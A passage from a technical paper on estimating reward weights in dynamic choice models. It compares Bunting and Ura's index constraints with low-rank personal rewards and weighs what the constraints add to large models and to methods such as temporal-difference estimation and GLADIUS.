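The low-rank model and Bunting and Ura's equations both restrict reward weights to a smaller space, but they use different evidence. The low-rank model gets its shared vectors from differences between people, while the equations get their constraint matrix from differences between states where people make the same choices equally often. That matrix restricts weights that everyone has in common. The two approaches overlap when k = 1, because everyone then has the same relative weights and differs only in strength. The index constraints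 still hold in that case as long as nobody's coordinate is negative. With k = 2, fight fans and romance fans fit the low-rank model perfectly, but the constraints give the false result from the previous section.

The two restrictions can also work together. Suppose all users share some weights and differ only along k directions. The analyst can then match states that agree on the k corresponding sums of features, as with the disputed features in the previous section. If 300 continuous features don't predict the next state, users differ along five directions, and there are two actions, the matches give 294 equations for the shared weights. But the analyst has to find the five directions first, and the equations add nothing if the shared weights are a combination of those directions.

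A low-rank model can fail badly for unusual users. If the shared vectors are learned mostly from people who disagree about length and humour, they may leave out what matters to someone who uses a screen reader, and no choice of coordinates for that user can represent it.

### From 11 weights to 360 million

The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe has 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip in its training data. Part of the saving in Bunting and Ura's 11-parameter search came from needing fewer starting points, and that part probably would not carry over to a model of that size.

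Developers train networks with gradients, and automatic differentiation computes the whole gradient in a few times the time it takes to evaluate the objective once. Removing some parameters therefore barely speeds up a step, unlike in a search that has to test each weight separately. Developers also rarely train a very large network from many starting points. Most of the parameters aren't weights in an index, so the constraints wouldn't apply to them anyway. If they did, the constraint matrix would have 130 quadrillion entries.

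A linear reward on a few hundred features is more realistic, and the matching itself is then feasible. A log with 100,000 observations has about five billion pairs. If one in a thousand matches and there are 300 features, summing the product tables takes roughly 450 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in minutes.

Finding good matches is harder. Suppose each quantity is evenly and independently distributed, and the analyst accepts differences of up to 5 per cent of its range. About a tenth of the pairs then agree on any one quantity. If the pairs must agree on a choice probability and eight transition sums, only about four of the five billion remain.

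Estimating the choice probabilities without a model is even harder. Averaging over the nearest 1 per cent of observations means including states that differ by up to 60 per cent of each feature's range when there are nine features, and by up to 98.5 per cent when there are 300. Under the usual smoothness assumptions, halving the error takes about 90 times as much data with nine features and about 10⁴⁵ times as much with 300, which no log could provide.

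A neural network could do much better if choices depend on the features only through two weighted sums, the reward index and the transition index. The analyst could build this restriction into the network by passing it only those two sums. But training the network would then also estimate the direction of the reward weights, so the constraint matrix would add little.

### Combining these methods with index constraints

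| Method | Form of the reward | Hidden types | What the constraints could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference estimation | Linear | Yes, with EM | Fewer free weights and starting points |
| Neural value approximation | Any | One value function per type | Fewer trial rewards, if the reward is linear |
| GLADIUS | Any | No | Very little |
| Unnested fixed point | Any, but faster only if nonlinear | Untested, after sorting people | Fewer starts, for an invertible function of an index |
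| Debiased inference | Any | No | No precision beyond the index assumptions |
| Low-rank personal rewards | Linear in shared features | Yes | Equations for weights that everyone shares |

Penalizing reward differences between matched states would help GLADIUS little, because the softmax model already implies that these rewards are equal. The penalty could at most reduce noise.

Oğuz and Bray say that the unnested fixed point improves on existing methods only when the reward is nonlinear, while the constraints need a linear index. Both the method and the constraints could help when the reward is, for example, the exponential of a linear index, but extra starts already take little time. In the detergent model, cutting the number of starts from 21 to six would have reduced the total time by only about 9 per cent.

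Temporal-difference estimation with hidden types looks like the best method to combine with index restrictions. Its reward is linear, and the objective that EM maximizes still has several peaks, so a smaller search would help. But the analyst would lose part of the benefit of not modelling transitions, because matching requires knowing which weighted sums predict the next state, and the correction for sorting by type uses the transition probabilities. Building the matrix from first choices alone could avoid that correction, and the analyst could still compute the discounted totals from the full log.

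Computing values faster shortens each trial, and the constraints reduce the number of trials, so the speedups would multiply. But each leaves less time for the other to save. If faster value computation cut Bunting and Ura's 15-hour search a hundredfold, the constraints could save at most nine minutes.
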